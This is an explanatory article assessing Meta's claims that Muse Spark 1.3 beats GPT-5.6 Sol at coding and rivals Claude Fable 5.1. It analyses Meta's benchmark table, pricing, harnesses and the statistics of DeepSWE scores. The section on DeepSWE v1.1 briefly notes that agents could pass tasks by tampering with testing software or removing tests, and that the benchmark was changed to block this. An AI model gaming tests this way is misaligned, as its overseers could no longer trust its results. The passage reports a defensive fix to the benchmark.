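# How Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 compares with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on benchmarks

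## What Alexandr Wang claimed, and the models he compared

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, a large language model, on 2 September 2026. In a Bloomberg interview about the release, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said it was better at coding than OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and called it competitive with Anthropic's leading model, Claude Fable 5.1.

There is some support for the coding lead over GPT-5.6 Sol and less for parity with Fable 5.1. Muse Spark 1.3 beats Sol on two of the three coding tests in the table on Meta's developer page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, and ties it on the third, though at a setting that customers could not yet use. The lead is narrower on a broader index from an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, whose *Muse Spark 1.3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 62 and Sol 61. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026)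 reports a score of 66 for Fable 5.1 on the same index.

### Wang's words and the reporters' words

Most accounts of the claim go back to Wang's Bloomberg interview, and the outlets that relayed it quoted only fragments of his answers, without the questions. SiliconANGLE's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes the most. In it, Wang calls Muse Spark 1.3 "competitive" with Fable 5.1 and "better than" GPT-5.6 Sol, and says it "outperforms any of the current Chinese models out there". TechRepublic quoted the first two comparisons and added that Wang called the release Meta's "biggest jump so far on model performance".

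The outlets differ on whether Wang's claim that Muse Spark 1.3 is better than GPT-5.6 Sol applies only to coding. TechRepublic, The Next Web (*Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*) and Outlook Business (*What Is Muse Spark 1.3?*) limit that claim to software development, but they don't limit the comparison with Fable 5.1. SiliconANGLE reports that the model is better than Sol "especially" at generating code, which would make coding the strongest part of a wider claim. The word "especially" is outside the quotation marks in the article, so it may be the reporter's addition.

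Some Chinese coverage has Wang putting the two models "on par", which is stronger than "competitive". *Meta发布最强AI模型Muse Spark 1.3，编码能力超GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), a news item on the portal 凤凰网 (ifeng), paraphrases him with 持平, "level with". Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) used the same word in the summary of *Meta发布更强大AI模型，声称进一步缩小了与竞争对手差距*, an article for the financial site Wallstreetcn, but in the body he put 旗鼓相当, "evenly matched", in quotation marks. This is probably a translation of "competitive", since English-language outlets quote that word at the same point. If so, "on par" is a paraphrase that became stronger in translation. Both Chinese articles also mention coding before the two comparisons, in a sentence that can be read as applying it to both.

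A narrower version of the claim, that Muse Spark 1.3 matches Fable 5.1 only on "select coding metrics", has no visible source in any of these six reports, and its origin remains unclear. The closest wording is Meta's own marketing claim, on its developer page, that the model "performs competitively with frontier models across several coding evals" (evaluations). That is much more cautious than what the press took from the interview.

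Wang also spoke to Axios for *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), where he said the model was "very competitive with frontier models", the industry's term for the most capable models of the moment, but named no rival. OpenAI had announced the day before that it would soon release a more advanced model called Astra, and Bao reported that Wang acknowledged this in the Bloomberg interview. The OpenAI flagship he compared with Muse Spark 1.3 was therefore already due to be replaced.

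### The models

Meta released the first version of Muse Spark in April 2026, version 1.1 in July and version 1.2 in August. Version 1.1 was the first that developers had to pay for. Developers can use version 1.3 through Muse Code, Meta's coding tool, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Meta charges by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. A million input tokens cost $1.25 and a million output tokens cost $4.25, the same as for version 1.2. Meta also sells a "contributor" version at $0.10 and $0.20 to customers who let it use their work to improve its products.

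Claude Fable 5.1 had been on general sale for one day when Meta made its announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) dates its release to 1 September and gives its price as $10 for input and $50 for output. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and that only participants in the company's trusted access programs can use Mythos. Fable's safeguards cause some requests about subjects such as cybersecurity to receive more restricted responses, so a test that covers those subjects may measure the safeguards as well as the model.

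GPT-5.6 Sol was the oldest of the three models. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Luna, Terra and Sol, which Platformer described as "good," "better," and "best" in *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. OpenAI began previewing them to a small group of partners on 26 June at the US government's request, according to the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The general release followed on 9 July, according to the cloud storage company Box's model listing. OpenAI's launch post named benchmarks on which it said Sol beat the Claude Fable model available at the time, Platformer noted. A lead over Sol would therefore have been significant in July, but somewhat less so eight weeks later.

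Sol initially cost $5 for input and $30 for output. On 21 August, OpenAI cut the prices to $4 and $20. A post on the company's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, lists the old and new prices. AWS described the cut as promotional and available at least through 21 November in *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), so the lower price applied when Wang spoke.

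| Model | Maker | General release (2026) | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 2 September | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 9 July | $4 | $20 |

At these rates, an output token from Sol costs nearly five times as much as one from Muse Spark 1.3, and one from Fable 5.1 costs nearly twelve times as much. The costs of a finished job don't necessarily differ by the same ratios, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work.

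Meta's table has no column for Fable 5.1. It represents Anthropic with Claude Opus 5, which belongs to a separate line of models, so a win over Opus 5 doesn't show that Muse Spark 1.3 beats Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is the successor to Fable 5, which was released in June as one of Anthropic's two most capable models, according to a September Axios report.

Newer models have since overtaken all three. Anthropic now sells Claude Fable 5.2, priced at $8 and $40 on its page *Claude Fable 5.2*, and OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. Wang's claims describe the field as it stood in the first days of September 2026.

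### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. DeepSWE v1.1, one of the coding benchmarks in Meta's table, has 113 programming tasks. According to an article on Meta's results by the digital agency Tenten, a model gets credit for a task only if its code passes two sets of handwritten tests, one for the new function and one to check that nothing else has broken.

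Many of the benchmarks in this comparison use agentic tasks, in which the model works over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code editor. To fix a bug, for instance, it opens the relevant files, changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. An early mistake can spoil the later steps, so these tasks test persistence and self-correction as well as programming knowledge.

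A model produces only text, so it cannot open a file by itself. Other software, called a harness or scaffold, turns that text into commands, runs them and returns the results. The harness also sets limits, such as how long the model may keep trying. Meta obtained its DeepSWE score with mini-swe-agent, a simple open-source harness. The same model can do better in one harness than in another, so a gap between two models that worked in different harnesses may be partly due to the harness. Meta has tried to make its model less sensitive to the choice of harness. It said in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that it had trained the model across a diverse set of them.

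Reasoning effort sets how much a model thinks before and between its actions. More effort usually raises both the score and the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists six levels for the model: none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Meta's table shows Sol at max, but developers get medium by default. The table also shows Muse Spark 1.3 at max, which Meta held back at launch for further safety testing. The highest level customers could buy that day was xhigh, one step lower.

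Who ran the test also matters. A lab-run score is measured by the model's developer, while a public leaderboard is kept by the benchmark's owner or another outside body under its own rules. Meta's DeepSWE comparison combines the two. Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 itself and, as Tenten found in Meta's methodology, took the other models' scores from Datacurve's official leaderboard. A lab-run score can be accurate, but the developer chooses the settings and which results to publish, and it has a product to sell. SiliconANGLE qualified Wang's claims with a warning that companies can easily game the tests they publish.

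### What would confirm or refute each claim

The claim about GPT-5.6 Sol is the easier one to test, because "better than" at coding has a fairly plain meaning. The best confirmation would be a lead for Muse Spark 1.3 on several coding benchmarks run by someone other than Meta, with both models in the same harness and at comparable effort. The lead would also have to be larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same model on the same test. Independent coding results that put Sol ahead would refute the claim, and so would a consistent tie, since Wang said "better". A lead that appears only in Meta's own runs would neither confirm nor refute it. If Wang meant that the model is better in general and *especially* at code, as SiliconANGLE reports, coding scores would test only part of the claim.

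The comparison with Fable 5.1 is harder to pin down, partly because the surviving quotations do not show whether Wang meant coding or overall ability. If he meant coding, the relevant evidence is coding benchmarks run on both models under the same conditions. If he meant overall ability, a broad index is the better measure, and success at programming could not make up for a clear deficit in other kinds of work.

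The other reason is that "competitive" is harder to disprove than "on par". If Fable 5.1 led by several points on one fair test after another, the two models would not be on par, but Muse Spark 1.3 could still be called competitive, as a runner-up may be. The word may even refer to the market, where a somewhat weaker model at an eighth of the input price is a serious competitor. Meta was selling on price, and TechRepublic quoted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promising "frontier performance almost too cheap to meter". For "competitive" to mean anything as a claim about ability, Muse Spark 1.3 should beat Fable 5.1 on some shared tests and lose the others narrowly. The claim would be false if Fable 5.1 won nearly all of them by clear margins.

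## Meta's own table of results

The eleven-row table on Meta's developer page has no column for Claude Fable 5.1, so it provides direct evidence about Alexandr Wang's claim on GPT-5.6 Sol but only indirect evidence about his claim on Fable 5.1. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Muse Spark 1.3, max effort | Muse Spark 1.2, xhigh effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, max effort | Claude Opus 5, max effort |
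|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Producing professional documents and files (a rating, not a percentage) | 1754 | 1615 | 1710 | 1824 |
| JobBench | Office tasks that need tools and several sources | 64.9 | 61.6 | 45.4 | 65.7 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit / full completion | Operating a computer | 66.9 / 32.0 | 47.6 / 17.9 | 62.7 / 27.3 | 68.3 / 31.4 |
| DeepSearchQA | Web research | 90.3 | 85.9 | 93.1 | 90.4 |
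| Agentic IF Index | Following instructions (Meta's internal test) | 57.8 | 46.2 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows from start to finish | 49.6 | 38.2 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| MRCR, 256,000–512,000 tokens | Finding one passage in a very long input | 98.5 | 66.3 | 91.5 | – |
| MRCR, 512,000–1 million tokens | The same, with longer inputs | 98.1 | 55.5 | 73.8 | – |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long programming tasks | 75.4 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
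| SWE-Atlas Codebase QnA | Answering questions about existing code | 59.4 | 46.2 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 88.8 | 82.9 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

### Wins and losses

Muse Spark 1.3 beats Sol in eight rows, loses in two (DeepSearchQA and the Agentic IF Index) and ties on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Two of the eight wins are on the same benchmark, MRCR, which has a row for each of two input lengths. The winning margins range from 2.4 points on DeepSWE to 24.3 in the longer MRCR range, with a 19.5-point lead on JobBench. Both losses are by a little under three points.

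Opus 5 has scores in nine of the rows. Muse Spark 1.3 leads it in all three coding rows and trails it in five of the other six. In the sixth, OSWorld 2.0, the result depends on the scoring method. Most of Opus 5's leads are small: 0.1 points on DeepSearchQA, 0.7 on AutomationBench, 0.8 on JobBench and 1.3 on the Agentic IF Index.

Opus 5 is at best a stand-in for Fable 5, Anthropic's previous flagship. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) gave Opus 5 a score of 61 and Fable 5 a 60 on the firm's general index. Fable 5.1 later reached 66. Muse Spark 1.3 trails Opus 5 in most of the non-coding rows, so it is unlikely to match Fable 5.1 in that kind of work, though the table can't confirm this.

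Muse Spark 1.3 beats Muse Spark 1.2 in every row of Meta's table, often by a wide margin. But Meta ran the new model at max effort and the old one at xhigh, as *Muse Spark 1.3 vs Claude Opus 5*, a blog post by Eden AI, which sells access to many models, points out. For two of the non-coding rows, the new model also has scores at xhigh, so the effect of the higher effort setting can be separated from that of the new model. On GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 1615 for version 1.2, 1709 for version 1.3 at xhigh and 1754 for version 1.3 at max, so about a third of the gain in Meta's table comes from the higher effort setting. On OSWorld 2.0, the share is about half. *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives the new model a partial-credit score of 57.2 at xhigh, roughly midway between the old model's 47.6 and the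 new one's 66.9 at max.

At xhigh, the highest setting customers could buy on launch day, Muse Spark 1.3 trailed Sol by one rating point on GDPval-AA v2 and by 5.5 points on OSWorld 2.0. Two of its eight wins therefore depend on the max setting, which Meta had opened to customers by 5 September, according to IntuitionLabs.

### Office work

GDPval is a set of practical work tasks OpenAI collected from 44 occupations in nine major US industries. Artificial Analysis turned 220 of them into GDPval-AA v2. PyTorchKR's *Meta, Muse Spark 1.3 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, reports that Meta used all 220. The model reads reference files, runs code, browses the web and submits a finished document, spreadsheet or slide deck. In one task that Meta reproduced in its launch post, the model acts as a mechanical engineer and must turn airflow simulation data and a computer model of a wing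 into a PDF report with six prescribed sections. In another, it acts as an audio engineer and must correct mistakes in a bass guitar part while keeping the recording's rough 1970s sound.

There is no answer key for work like this. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, judges compare two models' submissions without knowing which model produced which, and the outcomes feed an Elo rating, a system that chess players use. Only the difference between two ratings matters for a prediction. On the conventional Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

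1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

If Artificial Analysis uses that scale, Muse Spark 1.3's 44-point lead over Sol means judges would prefer its work in about 56% of pairings. Opus 5 is 70 points ahead of Muse Spark, which would win about 40% of pairings against it. Both differences are modest. At xhigh, Muse Spark is one point behind Sol, so the odds would be about even.

The GDPval-AA v2 row has better independent support than most of the table. Artificial Analysis tested both Muse Spark models itself, and its ratings of 1754 and 1615 match Meta's. But these ratings can change. In August, the firm rated Muse Spark 1.2 at 1631 and Opus 5 at 1852, which is 16 and 28 points higher than in Meta's table a month later. A lead of 44 points is larger than either change, but not by enough to assume it will last. The firm has since moved to version 2.1 of the test. Artificial Analysis'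 *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets that version's scale by giving a DeepSeek model a rating of 1600, so newer ratings aren't directly comparable with those in Meta's table.

The judges are AI models too. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, objected to this in June and also questioned the human reference point, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026). Artificial Analysis rates the work of human experts at about 1000. Taken literally, that rating means Muse Spark 1.3 would beat a human expert in nearly 99% of pairings under the Elo formula, which is hard to believe without knowing more about how the firm arrived at the human rating. An error in that rating would not change the odds between Muse Spark 1.3 and Sol, which depend only on the gap between those two models' ratings, but a shared preference among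 the AI judges for one model's style could.

JobBench covers 35 white-collar occupations and grades each piece of work against a rubric for that task. Sol scores 45.4, about 20 points below both Muse Spark 1.3 and Opus 5 and 16 below Muse Spark 1.2. Sol trails by more here than in any other office or computer-use row. It may be weak at these tasks, or the test's tools and instructions may have suited it badly. Neither Eden AI nor Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), the two most detailed accounts of Meta's method, reports who produced the 45.4. Without that information, the size of Muse Spark 1.3's lead over Sol deserves little weight.

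AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications. IntuitionLabs describes it as 600 realistic workflows scored by a fixed check of the end state, such as whether the right record is in the right place. No AI judges the results, which removes one source of doubt about the scores. Muse Spark 1.3 completes about half of the work, 2.9 points more than Sol and 0.7 less than Opus 5.

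### Computer use, web research and following instructions

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer over a long series of steps. Meta lists two scores for it, one that gives partial credit for the parts of a task a model completes and a stricter one that counts only fully completed tasks. All the models do much worse on the stricter score, with Muse Spark 1.3 dropping from 66.9 to 32.0. Muse Spark 1.3 beats Sol on both scores. Opus 5 earns more partial credit than Muse Spark 1.3, 68.3 to 66.9, but Muse Spark 1.3 is slightly ahead on the stricter score, 32.0 to 31.4, which is close to a tie. The stricter score is probably more useful to someone who wants to hand over a job completely.

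DeepSearchQA asks questions whose answer is a list of items that the model has to find on the web. When Meta evaluated the first Muse Spark in April, it had another AI model compare each list with the correct one and compute an F1 score, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*. F1 combines the proportion of listed items that are right with the proportion of right items that are listed, so a model loses points both for padding its list with guesses and for stopping early. If the correct list has ten items and a model returns nine of them plus one wrong one, both proportions are 90%, and so is the F1 score. Assuming that Meta still scores the test this way, Muse Spark 1.3's score of 90.3 is about as good as the result in that example. Sol scores 93.1.

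The Agentic IF Index is Meta's own test of how well a model follows instructions during long tasks, and outsiders can't rerun it. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 11.6 points higher than version 1.2 but still came last of the three leading models. Meta says in its launch post that the model follows long instructions more reliably "than earlier Muse Spark models", which is consistent with this result because it doesn't compare the model with competitors. Meta's choice to publish an internal test that its own model lost makes the table as a whole slightly more credible.

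### Long inputs

MRCR measures retrieval from a very long input. According to IntuitionLabs, the version Meta used places eight target passages in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce a specific one. The passages resemble each other, so searching for a keyword is not enough. For instance, if the conversation contained eight poems on the same subject, the model might have to reproduce the fifth, which would require keeping track of their order.

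Muse Spark 1.2 was poor at this, scoring 66.3 on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 55.5 on inputs of up to a million. Muse Spark 1.3 scores 98.5 and 98.1, so it improved by 42.6 points on the longest inputs and hardly gets worse as they grow. Sol falls from 91.5 to 73.8 over the same range. This is Muse Spark 1.3's clearest lead in the table, and it is much too large to come from one or two lucky answers. Opus 5 has a dash in both rows, which Meta does not explain on its page.

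A model that can find a passage doesn't necessarily understand it, and Tenten warned that the MRCR result does not show reliable comprehension of a million-token code repository. Artificial Analysis's long-input test, AA-LCR, which requires models to reason about what they have read, provides some support for that warning. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 79% on it at both effort levels, down from 83% for version 1.2, even though its MRCR score rose to almost perfect. MRCR also doesn't involve writing code, so these two wins over Sol don't directly support Wang's claim about programming.

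### How Meta obtained the scores

Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 through its own API. Tenten found from Meta's methodology report that the competing models' scores came from Meta's own runs, official leaderboards and results published by the models' developers. Where comparable figures existed, Meta used the highest score on the benchmark's main measure.

Taking the highest figure favors Meta's competitors. If Sol scored 70 on a leaderboard, 73 in OpenAI's report and 68 in Meta's own run, Meta would print 73. This makes it harder for Meta to come out ahead on a benchmark by testing a competitor's model badly. It also tends to overstate the competitor's score a little, because scores vary partly by chance from run to run.

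The rule doesn't help where Meta's run is the only one. This must be true of the Agentic IF Index, which nobody else can access, and it may be true of other rows. Meta cautioned in the report that its settings for other companies' models were a best effort and might not be the ones their developers would choose. In its April methodology, Meta explained that for agentic tests it ran itself, it put every model in the same framework, with the same kind of tools and system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before a task). It acknowledged that this setup might not be tuned for other companies' models or bring out their best performance.

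Testing every model in one framework is defensible because it keeps the conditions equal, but Meta develops its models alongside that framework. If Sol was trained to edit files with a different tool, for example, it may take unnecessary steps or make mistakes that it would not make in OpenAI's own software. The bias would favor Muse Spark 1.3, and its size is unknown.

The coding rows mix sources as well: the leaderboard scores for DeepSWE stand alongside a Terminal-Bench tie that Meta measured in its own framework.

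Meta also decided which benchmarks to include. In April it had tested the first Muse Spark on agentic work, graduate-level science questions, medical questions, and charts and other images. The September table leaves out the science, medical and image tests. IntuitionLabs looked for a Muse Spark 1.3 score on MMMU-Pro, a demanding test of reasoning about images, and found none, although Meta advertises the model's ability to interpret images and video and had published a method for that test in April. The selection makes sense for a release aimed at coding and long agentic tasks, but it means that the eight wins out of eleven cover only areas Meta had been working on.

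### Two figures that changed

Copies of the table from the days after the launch differ from the current one in two scores. Eden AI lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 89.4 on DeepSearchQA and 49.4 on AutomationBench, while Meta's developer page now lists 90.3 and 49.6. Tenten, which checked its article against Meta's official table on 4 September, also lists 49.4 for AutomationBench.

Meta probably revised the figures, since two separate articles are unlikely to have made the same copying error. The developer page has no note about a change, and neither article mentions one. A rerun, a correction to the grading or a typing mistake could explain the difference.

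The order of the models is the same with either set of numbers. On DeepSearchQA, Muse Spark 1.3 trails Opus 5 by a full point in one set and by 0.1 in the other. That 0.9-point difference is larger than Opus 5's lead on JobBench or AutomationBench. Meta's table has no margins of error, so readers can't tell how much a score would change if Meta reran the test, and rows this close are best read as ties.

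### The Llama 4 dispute

Some of the suspicion about Meta's benchmark results goes back to Llama 4, the model family it released in April 2025. In *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, a Fortune article about Muse Spark 1.1, Weiss (2026) recalled the accusations Meta faced that month over its results and the company's denial that it had trained on test sets. A model trained on a test set has already learned from the questions used to measure it, so its score overstates how well it would do on new problems.

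A separate complaint concerned LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta promoted a high ranking there for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but developers could only download a different version. Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but many readers missed it.

None of this is evidence that the scores for Muse Spark 1.3 are wrong. Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the Muse models, was set up after the Llama 4 release, and Artificial Analysis obtained the same GDPval-AA v2 rating that Meta printed. Meta's decision to advertise scores at a setting customers could not yet use faintly resembles the LMArena episode, but this time Meta labeled the column "max", said in the launch post that the setting would come later, and released it within days. Anyone willing to pay for the tokens can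 now rerun the public benchmarks. The history is a good reason to want such reruns before accepting a lead of one or two points, particularly on DeepSWE, where Meta's own run is the only source for the winning score.

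## DeepSWE: the long coding tasks

Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4% on DeepSWE v1.1, 2.4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.4 above Claude Opus 5. Its lead over Sol amounts to fewer than three of the 113 tasks, too few to show that Muse Spark 1.3 is the better programmer. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 67.4% comes from Anthropic's own test. Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 was about five points lower than the public leaderboard's, so differences in testing may explain more of the eight-point gap between Muse Spark 1.3 and Fable 5.1 than differences between the models do.

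### How a task works

Datacurve built DeepSWE from 91 open-source repositories, with tasks in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. Most repositories supply only one task, so a model gains little from knowing a particular project well. AI Engineer (2026), in a summary of a conference talk about the benchmark, contrasts this with SWE-Bench Pro, which takes many more tasks from about forty repositories.

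Many coding benchmarks reuse changes that programmers have already made to a project, so the answers are on the web and a model may have seen them in training. For DeepSWE, Datacurve had new tasks written and never submitted the solutions to the projects. *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside review of the first version, spot-checked one task, a matchEach feature for the TypeScript library ts-pattern, and found no trace of it in the library's code, proposed changes or issue reports. Datacurve now publishes the tasks with their tests and reference solutions, so later models could train on them, but there is no evidence that any of the models compared here did.

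A test begins with a fixed version of a repository inside a container, a sealed environment without general internet access. The harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a written description of a feature to add or a fault to fix. The model explores, edits and runs the code, then commits its changes, saving them to the project's history as finished work. In June, the models on the leaderboard averaged between 70 and 149 steps per task. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an index of all the tasks, labels 45 of them "intricate" because they involve several rules and many edge cases.

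The grader then copies the committed changes into a fresh container and runs hand-written tests that the model has never seen. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the benchmark's documentation, the tests accept any solution that behaves correctly, whatever its internal structure. If the task is to add a search option, for example, they should check only what a search returns. The grader also records the fraction of tests passed, but the leaderboard gives no partial credit.

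Each model goes through the full set four times at each reasoning effort, which makes 452 attempts. The leaderboard score, pass@1, is the share of those attempts that pass:

pass@1 = attempts that pass / attempts scored.

A task a model solves in three of its four attempts therefore counts as three-quarters of a success. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard's data, says that running out of time or exceeding the model's input limit counts as a failure, but errors by the company serving the model don't count.

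### What changed in v1.1

Datacurve released v1.1 in June 2026. It kept the tasks but changed how it ran and graded them (*DeepSWE v1.1*, 2026). The main change was to move grading out of the container where the agent works, to stop agents from passing a task by tampering with the testing software. The grader now also lists every test by name, so a test the agent removed or prevented from running shows up as missing or failed.

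Datacurve also deleted the projects' later history in v1.1. In the first version, an agent could in principle have searched that history for a change resembling the task and copied it. Datacurve checked whether the projects had since added anything similar to the tasks and found no cases, so this form of cheating had not affected the earlier scores.

Datacurve also repaired some tasks that had broken because outside software they relied on had changed, and others whose tests passed or failed unpredictably. *Auditing DeepSWE* had found reference solutions that failed their own tests.

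Datacurve published scores for ten combinations of model and effort under both v1 and v1.1. From v1 to v1.1, GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67% at xhigh effort but rose from 48% to 54% at medium. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. The average change, up or down, was 3.3 points, which is more than Muse Spark 1.3's lead over Sol. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, but v1 scores shouldn't be compared with v1.1 scores when the models are this close.

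### Meta's run and the public leaderboard

The competitors' DeepSWE scores in Meta's table come from the public leaderboard. When Tenten checked it on 4 September, Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash shared first place at 74%, with Sol at 73%. Muse Spark 1.3 was not listed.

There is no sign that Datacurve later added Muse Spark 1.3 to its leaderboard. MindStudio's blog post *Meta Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) said the model was still missing a few days after its release, and complained that its work on a real project fell short of its score. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a collection of scores that often records who measured them, includes figures taken from the leaderboard on 22 September. None of its 25 highest scores is a Muse Spark 1.3 result attributed to Datacurve.

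A reader commenting on Tenten's article argues that a developer's run and a leaderboard run are different measurements even in principle, because the developer chooses the harness and the rules for retries. This objection is weaker here than usual because Meta used the leaderboard's own harness, and the tasks and grader are public. But developers still choose some settings. For example, according to LLM Reference, MiniMax and Meituan both used mini-swe-agent, but MiniMax limited its model's input to 512,000 tokens while Meituan allowed a million.

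The scores Meta's table gives for Sol (73.0) and Opus 5 (74.0) may also be less precise than they look, because the leaderboard's page shows only whole percentages. If Sol's score was rounded, the unrounded score could be anywhere from 72.5 to 73.5, which is consistent with the 72.7 OpenAI published at Sol's launch. Muse Spark 1.3's lead over Sol would then be between 1.9 and 2.9 points.

Meta appears to have run the test several times, because a single run that counted every task couldn't produce a score of 75.4%. Solving 85 tasks would give 75.2%, and solving 86 would give 76.1%. Four runs with 341 successes in 452 attempts would give 75.4%, as would five runs with 426 successes in 565.

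Part of the 20-point gain over Muse Spark 1.2 may come from running at max effort instead of xhigh. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54% at xhigh and 59% at max on the leaderboard in June. If the setting made the same difference for Muse Spark 1.3, it would score about 70% at xhigh, the highest effort setting available on launch day. That would be below Sol's score at max.

### How much a 2.4-point lead means

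On 113 tasks, 2.4 points is 2.7 tasks. The lead over Opus 5 is 1.6 tasks.

Datacurve could have written 113 other tasks of the same kind, and the models' scores on those would have been somewhat different. The usual estimate of this variation is the standard error, where p is the score as a proportion and n is the number of tasks:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.754 × 0.246 / 113) ≈ 0.041, or about 4 points.

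A 95% margin is roughly twice that, or 8 points either way. The formula is for a single attempt at each task. Four attempts average out some of the luck within a task, so the standard error could be as low as 2 points if all the tasks were equally hard for the model. It stays near 4 if the model almost always passes some tasks and almost always fails the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the testing and risk document published with the model, reports this second pattern on a benchmark of scientific work. For two-thirds of the tasks, a given model's success rate was either at least 80% or at most 20%. If DeepSWE is similar, 4 points is the better estimate.

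Muse Spark 1.3 and Sol worked on the same tasks. An unusually easy task raises both scores and a hard one lowers both, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Comparing the two models' results task by task, called a paired comparison, is therefore more precise than treating their scores as independent. If the models had worked on different sets of tasks, their errors would combine to nearly 6 points, and a lead of 2.4 points would mean very little.

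In a paired comparison, only the tasks on which the models differ affect the lead. Suppose each model makes one attempt at every task. Muse Spark 1.3 alone solves b of them, and Sol alone solves c. The lead is then (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

The table applies this to three invented cases, each with a lead of three tasks.

| Solved only by Muse Spark 1.3 | Solved only by GPT-5.6 Sol | Lead, in points | Standard error, in points |
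|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

A given lead is stronger evidence when the models disagree on fewer tasks, but even the last case is weak evidence. If two equally good models disagreed on three tasks, one of them would win all three a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses come up all heads or all tails a quarter of the time. Repeated runs would make the estimate somewhat more precise, but they wouldn't add new tasks.

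Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* has task-by-task results for 68 model configurations on all 113 tasks. A paired comparison with Muse Spark 1.3 would need the same data from Meta's run, but Meta's table gives only the overall score.

The margins on the leaderboard measure how much a model's score varies when it repeats the same 113 tasks. In June they ranged from ±1 point for Kimi K2.7 Code to ±6 for GPT-5.5 at xhigh. They don't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so a model with a margin of ±1 could still score several points higher or lower on a different set of tasks.

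Even so, run-to-run variation alone could explain Muse Spark 1.3's lead. If its score and Sol's each had a margin of error of ±2 points, the margin on the difference would be √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, slightly more than the lead. With margins of ±1, it would be about 1.4 points, and Muse Spark 1.3 would probably lead again if the same test were repeated, though it would still be doubtful whether the lead extended to other programming work.

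The DeepSWE result fits Alexandr Wang's claim that Muse Spark 1.3 is better than Sol at coding, but it fits a tie almost as well. It makes it unlikely that Muse Spark is far behind Sol, unless Meta's run was unusually favorable.

### Fable 5.1 and the trouble with comparing two labs' runs

Anthropic's score of 67.4% for Fable 5.1 is an average of five runs at max effort. Anthropic does not name the harness. Taken at face value, the score puts Fable 5.1 eight points, or about nine tasks, behind Muse Spark 1.3. That would be a clear lead for Muse Spark 1.3 on this test, which is more than Wang claimed.

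Muse Spark 1.3's lead over Sol warrants caution because two published scores for Opus 5 differ by about five points, twice that lead. Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 reported 68.8%, also an average of five runs at max effort. The public leaderboard gives the model 74% at the same effort setting.

| Model | Score published by its developer | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4 | – |
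| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.8 | 74 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4 | – |

Anthropic may have used a different harness or different limits. Chance could also explain much of the gap, since two scores with margins of ±4 points can easily differ by five. Developers' figures sometimes closely match the leaderboard's, as Sol's does. Meta used 74 for Opus 5, the figure that made Meta's own lead smaller.

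Another outside leaderboard, Mercor's *DeepSWE*, uses the same 113 tasks but differs again from the others. Its highest score is 71.4%, though Mercor may not have tested the same models.

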